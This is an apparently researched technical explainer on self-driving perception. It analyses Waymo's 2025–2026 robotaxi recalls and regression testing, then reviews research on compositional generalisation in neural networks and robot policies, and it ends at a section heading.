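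Cercola and colleagues left Alpamayo's parameters unchanged but added a correction that pushes the path away from a known obstacle as the model generates it. When the correction used the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and the car no longer hit the stopped vehicle in any of the 24 scenes where it had to brake. The model could therefore plan a safe stop, but not reliably without the correction.

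A real car doesn't know an obstacle's exact position, so they also estimated the position from the model's own visual features. At new simulated sites, using this estimate reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% when the exact position was known. They consider reliably triggering the correction an unsolved problem when scenes look different from those used to train the estimate.

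This supports Waymo's and GM's decision to add a separate check of the path, at least for hazards that appear in their perception outputs. It doesn't show that their checks work, since neither company took part in these tests.

Closed-loop tests that record only whether the car crashed also reveal little about perception. A car that hits a mattress may have missed it or detected it without reacting, and one that stops in time may have done so only because the car ahead stopped. *NeuroNCAP* could separate these explanations for vehicles because both networks it tested also reported objects. Cercola and colleagues needed an extra program and carefully matched scenes to do so. They tested only six kinds of obstacle, so their result gives no detection rate for strollers or flooded roads.

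The same is true of WOD-E2E. Its leading systems differ in training data, size and planning method, and no published comparison replaces an integrated network's perception with separate detectors while keeping everything else the same. A developer could measure perception alongside driving by recording the list of detected objects in each test. Waymo's and GM's designs produce this list, but GGDriver doesn't, so engineers would first have to train an extra output to find out which hazards it detects.

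## What do the robotaxi recalls show about fixing one hazard at a time?

When a robotaxi drives past a school bus or into deep water, it may have missed the hazard or detected it and carried on. Recall filings are the best public evidence of which happened, because a US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy in a report to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. Waymo recalled its robotaxis five times between December 2025 and November 2026, each time over one kind of situation.

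A car can go wrong at three points. It can fail to detect a hazard, such as the school bus or the water. It can detect an object but misinterpret it, for instance by detecting a row of cones without identifying the lane behind them as closed. It can also detect and interpret the hazard correctly but respond badly. A better detector helps with the first kind of failure, and with the second if the missing fact is visible, like the state of a lamp, but it does little for the third.

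| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while its lamps still flashed | Software update, finished 17 November 2025 |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy still to come |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones and drove through at speed | Software update, finished 29 June 2026 |
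| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, with a final remedy still to come |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer directing traffic | Software update, finished 6 November 2026 |

The first three rows follow Waymo's filings. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the vehicle count for November, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the dates. Published dates differ for two of the recalls. The flood filing is dated 6 May, but some press reports give 30 April. NHTSA dates the June report 12 June, but the published version is dated 17 June.

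Waymo owns all of these cars and can update them remotely, so they don't have to go to a garage for a recall. In two of the five cases, Waymo had finished the update before it filed the recall.

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, which would make the two November recalls its seventh and eighth. According to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), one earlier recall concerned wrong predictions about how a towed vehicle would move, and another concerned how the cars responded to poles.

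### School buses

In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the car failed to detect the signals.

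The December recall had a different cause. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the path. The feature had existed for some time but did not cause this until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions.

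The cars had started to stop for the bus, but then prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. They mainly failed to respond correctly, because their software misjudged who was blocking whom. A separate school-bus detector would have reported the bus correctly but made no difference. Waymo doesn't say whether the new predictions were worse overall. They may well have been more accurate on average, in which case testing the prediction software alone would have shown an improvement.

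Waymo traced the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Its engineers identified the fault in October and rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the fix. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 by early December, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), and 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If the first of those nine happened in May, the August release can't have caused it, and the cars had at least one other problem with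 school buses.

An incident on 12 January 2026 points to another possible problem. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

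The recall's fix could have worked perfectly without preventing this incident. The car stopped, its software could not confidently identify what the sensors were detecting, and a person gave it the wrong answer. It then moved off too early, which from the outside looks just like the recalled defect. A detector that could read the bus's signals reliably would have helped here, because the car would not have needed a person's answer.

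In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. It reports that most of the incidents identified in its investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update. The weekly rate may still have fallen, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 40 weeks of term time followed. If the count runs up to the opening of the query, an unchanged rate would put about four in five incidents after the fix, so a smaller majority would mean the rate had dropped. The later incidents do show that the fix was incomplete or that other causes remained, and NHTSA intends to find out which.

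Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is only moderate evidence that the cars now stop for school buses, because part of that period was summer holiday and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation.

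### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road in San Antonio that had a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Because the car had detected the water, it is not clear that more training images of floods or a dedicated flood detector would have stopped it.

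The word "potentially" leaves some doubt about which of the other two failures it was. Cameras and lidar can find the surface of water but often can't measure its depth, so the car may have known only that the water might be too deep. It then had to choose under uncertainty. If driving into deep water costs *C* and stopping for a harmless puddle costs *c*, the car should stop once the probability of deep water exceeds

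$$\frac{c}{c+C}$$

If *C* is twenty times *c*, the threshold is just under 5%. A car that slowed down and kept going either estimated a very low probability or weighed the consequences badly. Waymo treats the defect as a problem with the car's response, writing that a car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such a lane.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This first remedy didn't change how the cars detect or respond to water. NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

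Keeping cars away from floods is difficult because it requires predicting where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Those streets may have had lower speed limits than the roads in the recall, so it isn't certain that Waymo's restrictions failed to work as intended.

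### Construction zones and closed lanes

Freeway construction caused Waymo more trouble than any other hazard in this period. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put what it calls operational mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where work was under way.

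In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo writes that the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The first fault is very different from the one in Phoenix, where the cars did not recognise the signs, because at least some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones but given more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo doesn't name that hazard or say how many of the seven cars had each fault.

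The update addressed both problems. It improved recognition of construction zones and raised their priority relative to other freeway hazards. It also made the car slow down if it detected that it might already be inside a zone, which is useful even when the first two changes fail. Waymo also made its remote workers better able to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

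Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in other states, and filed the closed-lane recall the following week.

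Waymo hasn't said publicly why the June update wasn't enough, and each possible cause would need a different repair. The update may have covered the layouts of cones and signs seen in April and May but not those seen in October. The cars were probably also passing more roadworks, since Waymo added freeway trips in Austin in September. A later release could also have undone part of the fix.

In one of the California incidents, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass a highway patrol car that was weaving slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Officers sometimes do this to hold back traffic, a manoeuvre called a traffic break, which Hogan describes from his own experience as a driver in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. There were no cones or signs, so even excellent police-car and cone detectors would have reported only a police car. The road was closed only by the police car's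 weaving, and a car has to interpret that movement over several seconds to know that it should stay behind.

### An officer's hand signal

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, police officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction, and the robotaxi stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer for a moment, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off into the path of a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, probably for the same collision, gives the location as Austin and the speed as 8 mph, and lists no injuries.

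Here detection, understanding and response all worked at first, but the car stopped applying an instruction once the person who had given it was out of view. A better detector can't help when an officer is behind a lorry. The outcome then depends on what the rest of the software retains, as it did in the Tempe crash, where Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

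Remembering an officer's command can also cause problems, because a car that waits for a second signal will block the junction indefinitely if the officer walks away while out of view. The software needs a rule, written or learned, for how long a command lasts and what cancels it. Waymo says only that the update improves the response to manual commands.

### The safety figures and what they leave out

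Waymo's general reply to its critics is to cite its crash record. According to NPR, the company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities. NPR adds that analyses by two outside publications support the claim that the cars are safer. By September 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* mentions a separate newspaper analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. A company spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

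These figures are consistent with the recalls. Waymo reports no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed-lane incidents of October and November, so those events don't count toward a crash rate. They still matter because a car that keeps passing stopped school buses will eventually pass one as a child steps out.

Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so even rare errors add up. At 3,000 encounters a week, a fleet that behaved correctly 99.9% of the time would still commit three violations a week, enough to alarm a school district. Waymo claims that its cars now do better than human drivers around school buses, which is believable given that five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin. But cars that do better than the average driver can still have a software defect, and because they share software, it would affect thousands of them at once.

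Waymo's January crash in Santa Monica, California, shows that good detection isn't enough to prevent a collision. A child ran into the road near her school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo also said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave around schools, including their speed.

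Small differences in speed matter a lot here. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to distance. Shedding the speed from 17 to 6 mph takes the same distance as stopping completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9\ \text{mph}$$

If the car had been going about 1 mph slower and had braked just as hard from the same point, it could have stopped before reaching her. The useful improvement might be for the car to account for children who may be hidden behind a parked car near a school, and to slow down before any of them is visible.

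### Why the recalls can't rank designs

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that Waymo made quick fixes for school buses, floods and construction zones, kept operating, and had further incidents each time. He comes close to blaming large shared networks when he asks whether the difficulty is "a surprise downside" of switching to end-to-end machine learning.

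His criticism of the process is strong, and the autumn incursions, which happened after he wrote, strengthen it. The question about machine learning is also fair, since retraining a shared network for one hazard can change how it handles others. But he presents no evidence that this happened. Several of the quick fixes were also limits on where the cars could drive, so their failure isn't evidence about how the networks learn. In the one case where Waymo has explained the cause in detail, a change to prediction conflicted with an existing feature. Such conflicts can easily occur between separately built modules, and they were a common complaint about older modular software.

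Waymo had already replaced most of its small modules with a few large models, but its recall filings for school buses, floods and construction don't show which of the faults lay in those models and which in the software around them. None of the three filings describes the networks in the recalled release or includes a log of what the cars detected at each moment. Waymo also left the field for the cause of the defect empty on all three NHTSA forms, though it explained the school-bus fault in the description of the defect.

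The recalls also don't show whether a fleet with a separate detector for each hazard would have missed more or fewer closed lanes than Waymo's, because no company runs such a fleet at a similar size. Even if one did, recall counts would be a poor way to compare the two fleets, because they rise with the number of cars, the range of roads the cars use, attention from reporters and regulators, and the company's willingness to file.

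Most of the faults Waymo has described involve priorities, memory or the meaning of a scene, and dividing the detectors differently would not have removed them. The clearest exceptions are the failures involving the Phoenix ramp signs and the January school bus, which better recognition could plausibly have prevented.

### Turning a failure into training data

Mobileye, the driver-assistance company with two separate perception channels, has proposed a more systematic way to repair rare failures. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two tools, Meteor and Genario. Meteor searches millions of hours of recorded driving for situations in which the system fails repeatedly. It excludes one-off events because training for them would not be useful.

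When Meteor finds a repeated failure, it proposes a reason. In Mobileye's example, the network gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. Meteor then searches for other recordings that fit that description and checks whether the system fails on those too. If it does, the recordings become training examples. Genario adds synthetic versions of the scene, varying the obstacle's shape, size and position, and then the light and weather.

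The checking step is the most valuable because it helps engineers find the cause of a failure. Suppose a car misses a plank at dusk. The cause could be the plank, the poor light or the shadow of a bridge, so adding dusk recordings might not help. Engineers can tell these explanations apart by retrieving recordings of planks at noon and of other obstacles at dusk. If the car also misses planks at noon, more dusk recordings won't fix the problem.

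Mobileye does not report how many weaknesses it found or how much training helped, so it is too early to say how well this works. Its published example is a detection failure, which suits the method. The method could have found more examples of ramp closure signs for Waymo. It would have been less useful for the flood unless the training examples also showed what to do next, because the car had already detected the water. In the school-bus case, more recordings of school buses would have addressed the wrong part of the system.

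Mobileye's post also doesn't describe any check on whether the new examples make the system worse at something else, which can happen in a shared network. In the CenterPoint experiment described earlier, showing the network extra examples of rare classes raised the scores for those classes but lowered the scores for common classes by about three percentage points.

### Checking a fix for harm to other hazards

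The basic method is regression testing, which means running the old and new software on the same scenes and checking whether anything got worse. A developer would keep a library of scenes for each hazard, including hazards the latest fix was not meant to affect.

Comparing totals doesn't show which scenes a new release broke. If the old software handles 990 of 1,000 school-bus scenes and a new release meant to improve construction zones handles 985, the new release could have broken five scenes and fixed none, or broken eight and fixed three. In the second case, if each change were equally likely to be a break or a fix, eight or more of the 11 changes would be breaks about 11% of the time. That result is inconclusive, but engineers can examine the eight broken scenes and may find that all of them involve a bus beside a row of cones.

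With many libraries, chance also produces false warnings. If each of 20 hazards has its own test with a 5% risk of a false warning, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

A stricter threshold reduces the false warnings but misses more real damage. Larger libraries help with both, but they are hardest to build for the rarest hazards. By the 3/*n* rule, testers need about 3,000 scenes of a given kind with no new failure to show that a release causes new failures in fewer than one in 1,000 such scenes.

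Separate detectors make one part of this easier because retraining one leaves the raw output of the others unchanged, but engineers still have to test everything that uses the merged list of objects. Waymo's August 2025 release would have passed any test limited to detectors, since the change was in prediction and the problem appeared in the decision to keep driving.

Catching that fault would have required simulating the whole system until the bus switched off its lamps and pulled in its stop arm. The cars slowed or stopped correctly at first, so they could have passed a test that scored only the next five seconds. Construction zones need scenes with two hazards at once, such as a closed lane beside a queue of stopped traffic, because a fault in how the system prioritizes hazards doesn't show when only one is present. Few fleets will have recorded many such scenes, so most would have to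 be simulated.

Developers can also release an update to part of the fleet first, as Waymo did with the school-bus fix, which took 12 days to reach every car. How much they learn from this depends on how common the hazard is. If the fleet meets 3,000 school buses a week and a tenth of the cars have the new software, those cars will meet about 500 in 12 days. If they commit no violations, the developer can conclude only that the violation rate is probably below 0.6%. The same cars might not meet any flooded roads in two dry weeks.

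## Does building a network from modules help it handle new combinations?

Suppose that hazards vary in four ways, with 20 object types, 10 poses, 8 kinds of weather and 10 road settings. These 48 values make 20 × 10 × 8 × 10 = 16,000 combinations, many of which will be extremely rare. If four values each occur in 1% of encounters, independently of one another, all four coincide about once in 100 million encounters. No fleet will record every combination, so a network has to handle some of them by using what it learned from other combinations, which is called compositional generalisation.

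An unlabelled mattress would be a novel class, a 21st object type. A school bus lying on its side in fog is only a new combination, because the training data may contain school buses, overturned vehicles and fog, but never together.

A network that treats each combination as a separate case has 16,000 cases to learn. One with a separate module for each attribute, such as object type or pose, has only 48 values to learn, provided it combines the modules' outputs correctly. Researchers have tested this idea mostly on simple commands and toy images, where they can control which combinations appear in training.

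### A familiar verb in a new command

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right". A network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions (here, a right turn and a jump, four times over). The commands use only 13 words and the answers only six actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time, and held out different commands in each experiment:

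| Commands held out for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, training included "jump" on its own and all the commands built from the other verbs. A person who understands "walk twice" and "jump" would also understand "jump twice", but the networks almost always failed. They did better when "turn left" was the command shown only on its own, because the left-turn action also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks learned how to use it in context.

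So it matters which combinations are missing, as well as how many. One network got about 93% of new commands right after training on a random 4% of all commands, because a random sample gives each word a variety of partners. The "jump" test removes all of one word's partners from training. Adding a few back quickly raised accuracy. With 8 longer "jump" commands in training, the network got 38.3% of the rest right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

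*Generalization without Systematicity* started a long debate about what SCAN measures. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that later tests that rearranged familiar words found more evidence of generalisation. It also reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but still made unsystematic errors. These networks were tiny by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what large models can do.

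*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) uses separate parts of a network for the structure of a command and the meanings of its words, and reports a substantial improvement over other recurrent networks on SCAN. This division suits SCAN well because "jump" and "walk" differ in meaning but fit into commands in the same way.

### Assembling a network for each question

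Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built a different network for each question about an image. Their system breaks up the question with a language parser and connects a small network, or module, for each piece. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module finds red regions and another finds circles. A third shifts attention to the area above the circles, a fourth finds where this area overlaps with the red regions, and a fifth checks whether anything is there. The modules learn these roles by training together on questions and answers, unlike per-hazard detectors that are each trained alone.

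The system was right 90.6% of the time on 244 yes-or-no questions about coloured shapes. An ordinary network was right 65.3% of the time, barely better than always giving the more common answer (63.0%). To test new combinations, Andreas and colleagues removed the most complex questions, which need six modules, from the training set. The system then answered 89.7% of those questions correctly, compared with 85.2% when it had trained on them.

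The advantage was much smaller on photographs. With a recurrent network added to process the whole question, the modular system scored 55.1%, compared with 54.1% for an earlier ordinary network. Most questions about photographs were simple, so combining modules helped less, and the parser often misread the complicated ones.

How the modules connect also matters. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) used images of five scattered letters and digits, with questions such as whether an A is to the left of a B. The 36 characters and four relations make 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each first character appeared with only one second character in training, and the test used all the other pairs. The training set always had a million examples, so a shortage of images can't explain the failures.

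Bahdanau and colleagues connected three modules in two ways. In a tree, two modules each look for one character and the third compares their positions. In a chain, each module passes its output to the next. The tree was nearly perfect on pairs of characters that were absent from training, while the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain could learn the task when training included every pair, but what it learned from fewer pairs didn't carry over to new ones. Two ordinary networks, MAC and FiLM, made errors on 13.7% and 34.7% of the new questions, so both did better than the chain.

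*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) cautions that modular and ordinary networks aren't directly comparable in such tests, because researchers give the modules the best layout in advance. The tree's score shows how much a correct division can help, but developers would first have to find that division themselves.

### Can training find the right division?

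Bahdanau and colleagues also let training choose between the tree and the chain. The network began with some probability of using the tree and adjusted it as it learned. The table shows the results for the hardest version, with two types of module:

| Starting probability of the tree | Final probability (Residual / Find) | Test error (Residual / Find) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% / 0% | 31.9% / 47.5% |
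| 50% | 56% / 94% | 1.6% / 0.8% |
| 90% | 96% / 100% | 0.2% / 0.4% |

Starting with equal odds on the two possible layouts worked well, but both versions failed when the right layout started with a 10% chance. A realistic problem has far more than two possible layouts, and Bahdanau and colleagues point out that giving the right one even a 10% chance would then be very lucky.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested the same question on a larger scale, with about 20,000 trained models. Their data follow between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest case, each rule *c* combines two inputs with its own weights:

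$$y=\alpha_c x_1+\beta_c x_2$$

The network receives the inputs and the rule's label. One version has no modules, and another has as many modules as rules and learns which to use. In a third, the researchers assign each rule its own module.

The version with assigned modules usually did best, especially when there were many rules. With only a few rules, the undivided network did about as well and sometimes better. Networks whose modules had to learn their own roles beat the undivided network, but often only slightly. Some modules were never used while others handled several rules, and this problem got worse with more rules.

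This evidence is less direct than Bahdanau's because every rule appeared in training, and the tests of unfamiliar data used more widely spread inputs or sequences of a different length rather than held-out combinations. But it suggests that developers can't just provide twenty modules and expect training to divide the work sensibly.

### When can a network fill in a missing combination?

Consider one internal feature of a network, such as a measure of brightness. Training covers three of the four combinations of two vehicles and two kinds of weather:

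| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry | 50 | 40 |
| School bus | 70 | Held out |

If vehicle and weather each add a fixed amount, rain lowers the feature by 10, so the missing value is

$$70+40-50=60$$

If rain instead multiplies the feature by 0.8, the missing value is 56. Rain might also affect the bus differently from the lorry, and then the missing value could be anything. All three explanations fit the training data perfectly. Choosing between them requires knowing, or correctly assuming, how the parts combine.

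Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, turn this into a theorem. They describe the output as

$$f(z)=C(\varphi_1(z_1),\ldots,\varphi_K(z_K))$$

Each *z* holds the properties of one part, each *φ* turns those properties into an intermediate result, and *C* combines the results. If the learned network uses the same *C* as the real process and fits the training data exactly, two main conditions, along with some technical ones such as smoothness, guarantee success on new combinations.

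The first is that training includes every value of each part that will appear in the test. For training data *P* and test data *Q*,

$$\operatorname{supp}P_{z_k}=\operatorname{supp}Q_{z_k}\quad\text{for every part }k$$

where "supp" means the set of values that occur. The second is that training reveals each part fully. If one shape always hides the left half of another, the network can't learn what that half looks like. In symbols, for each value of part *k*, some set of training examples *p* with that value must satisfy

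$$\operatorname{rank}\sum_p\frac{\partial C}{\partial\varphi_k}(\varphi(p))=M$$

where *M* is the number of values in the part's intermediate result. The derivative measures how changes in those values affect the output, so full rank means that the examples together reveal all of them.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested this with images of two shapes. Networks received each shape's position, size, colour and type, and had to draw the image. The divided network drew the two shapes separately and combined them with an overlay rule that the researchers supplied. The undivided one had about the same number of parameters. The scores are R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average:

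| Training images | Network | Familiar combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mix of everything | Undivided | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Random mix of everything | Divided | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Mostly one shape varying at a time | Undivided | 0.95 | −0.50 |
| Mostly one shape varying at a time | Divided | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The undivided network could draw the images when training covered everything, but failed on new combinations. When training left out a range of positions, the divided network failed in exactly that range. Its score over all combinations fell to 0.59 when the shapes always overlapped heavily.

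The theorem's conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. One version of the divided network broke the second condition and still did better than the original. The task is also the reverse of detection, since these networks draw an image from a correct description, while a detector has to work out the description from the image. Real scenes also rarely come with a known rule for how their parts combine.

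### Large networks without modules

More recent work suggests that an undivided network can learn to combine parts if its training data are varied enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained plain networks on artificial tasks. Each task combined a few components from a larger set, and the network received a description of which ones to use. Networks did better on held-out tasks as they grew larger and were trained on more of the different tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

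They also prove that a plain network can approximate every task in such a family to within an error *ε* using

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}+M\right)$$

neurons, where *M* is now the number of components. A network that memorised the combinations would have to grow far faster. The proof shows only that a suitable network exists, but the experiments suggest that ordinary training can find one. With 16 components and up to three per task, R² on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the description was a list, a sentence or a set of worked examples.

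Training must still include every component the network will need to handle. Redhardt and colleagues add that every group of components must sometimes appear with components outside that group. The same applies to the brightness table. If training included only lorries in dry weather and school buses in rain, the network couldn't separate the vehicle's effect from the weather's.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that training on more images of the same combinations isn't enough for a network to handle new ones. This doesn't contradict Redhardt and colleagues, whose result concerns training on more combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained an image network with a shared backbone and two heads, one for each of two attributes, such as shape and colour. When each attribute had only three values and training covered one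 combination per value, accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images.

Training on more varied combinations helped much more. When training included between a quarter and three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest reached 60% to 80%. Above three quarters, it passed 90% on most of the datasets. The network's features had also become nearly additive, so the features for a red square were close to the sum of a "red" part and a "square" part. Uselis and colleagues prove that if features are exactly additive and the attribute values are distinct enough, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others.

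That could save a lot of data, but only once the network has such features, and these networks had to be trained on most of the combinations to develop them. For the 16,000 road combinations, training on three quarters would mean covering 12,000. This is only a rough comparison, because Uselis and colleagues varied two attributes at a time, and larger sets of values also improved generalisation. Pre-training helps a network develop these features. CLIP and DINOv2, two large pre-trained image models, had partly additive features and exceeded 90% on some attributes, but neither was reliable on all of them.

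Step-by-step training can reduce the amount of data needed. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) trained a transformer, with the intermediate steps written out, to decide whether an odd number of selected bits are 1. After training on about 122 selections of bits, it handled about 6,400 new selections with over 95% accuracy. The written steps divided the problem into parts, although the network itself had no separate modules.

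Larger networks may not always be better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), the share of small networks that found a compositional solution fell as the networks got wider. The result is preliminary and comes from only ten networks per setting, so it's weak evidence against Redhardt's finding.

### Does dividing by hazard class match how situations vary?

A set of per-hazard detectors avoids the problem that Mittal and colleagues found, because engineers assign each detector its job. But it divides only one of the four factors, the type of hazard. Each of the 20 detectors must still handle 10 × 8 × 10 = 800 combinations of pose, weather and road setting, and the school-bus detector has to learn about rain from recordings of school buses.

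If all four factors contribute fixed amounts to a feature, as in the additive model, one shared model has 48 − 3 = 45 independent numbers to learn. (We subtract 3 because adding an amount to every value of one factor and subtracting it from every value of another leaves the feature unchanged.) Twenty separate models, each with its own effects for pose, weather and road setting, have 20 × (28 − 2) = 520. The extra numbers are useful if rain affects school buses and lorries differently, since the shared model can't represent that. If rain affects them similarly, each detector has to relearn the effect from fewer examples.

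A task can also be harder to learn when a network trains on that task alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), none of 40 networks learned a composite task from two billion examples of that task alone. Networks that also trained on the simpler tasks it was built from could learn it, usually within 200 million examples. It's unclear how often this happens with real tasks, according to the paper.

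*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) compared one network that identified both an object's category and its viewpoint with two networks that each identified one. The shared network did better on familiar combinations, but the separate networks did substantially better on new ones. This is the most direct evidence here for separate networks. However, it supports separating category from viewpoint, and it didn't test a separate network for each category, since both networks trained on every category.

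Motional's flashing-light head, described earlier, is closer to that kind of division than a school-bus detector, because it checks every kind of vehicle. Such a head could learn to recognize flashing lights from ambulances and police cars and then detect them on a school bus, if the lights look similar enough.

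## What have robots shown, and does it carry over to road hazards?

A robot has to turn camera images into movements, and one wrong movement can spoil a whole task. Robot experiments are therefore a harder test of compositional generalisation than labelling toy images, and closer to driving. In most of these experiments, a network learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. The newest networks are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

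### Exchangeable modules

Devin, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Modular Neural Network Policies for Multi-Task and Multi-Robot Transfer*, gave each simulated robot arm and each task its own module. The task module *g* processes data about the task, such as the camera image, and passes its output to the robot module *f*, which also receives the arm's joint angles:

$$\text{action}=f_{\text{robot}}\big(g_{\text{task}}(o_{\text{task}}),\,o_{\text{robot}}\big)$$

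In one experiment, the modules trained on 11 of the 12 combinations of three arms and four coloured blocks to reach for. In the twelfth, the four-link arm had to reach for the black block, and it ended 0.08 to 0.28 units away. With the module for a different block, it ended at least 1.65 units away. The paper gives distances instead of success rates. In another experiment, with three arms and three tasks, the held-out arm pushed a block to between 0.19 and 0.48 units from its target.

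Without further training, the combined modules failed on a third held-out combination, an arm pulling a drawer sideways, but with training they learned the task faster than a new network did. All three tests favored the modules because each held out only one combination. Devin and colleagues compared their modules with a random network and with the wrong module, so the results don't show that modules beat one shared network.

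The modules were also trained together, unlike per-hazard detectors. With so few robots and tasks, a robot module could learn a different way of using each task module's output, and would then fail with a new task module. Devin and colleagues reduced this problem by narrowing the connection between modules and randomly switching off parts of it during training. Per-hazard detectors avoid the problem by passing on boxes and labels in a fixed format, but this loses information.

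### Changing one thing at a time

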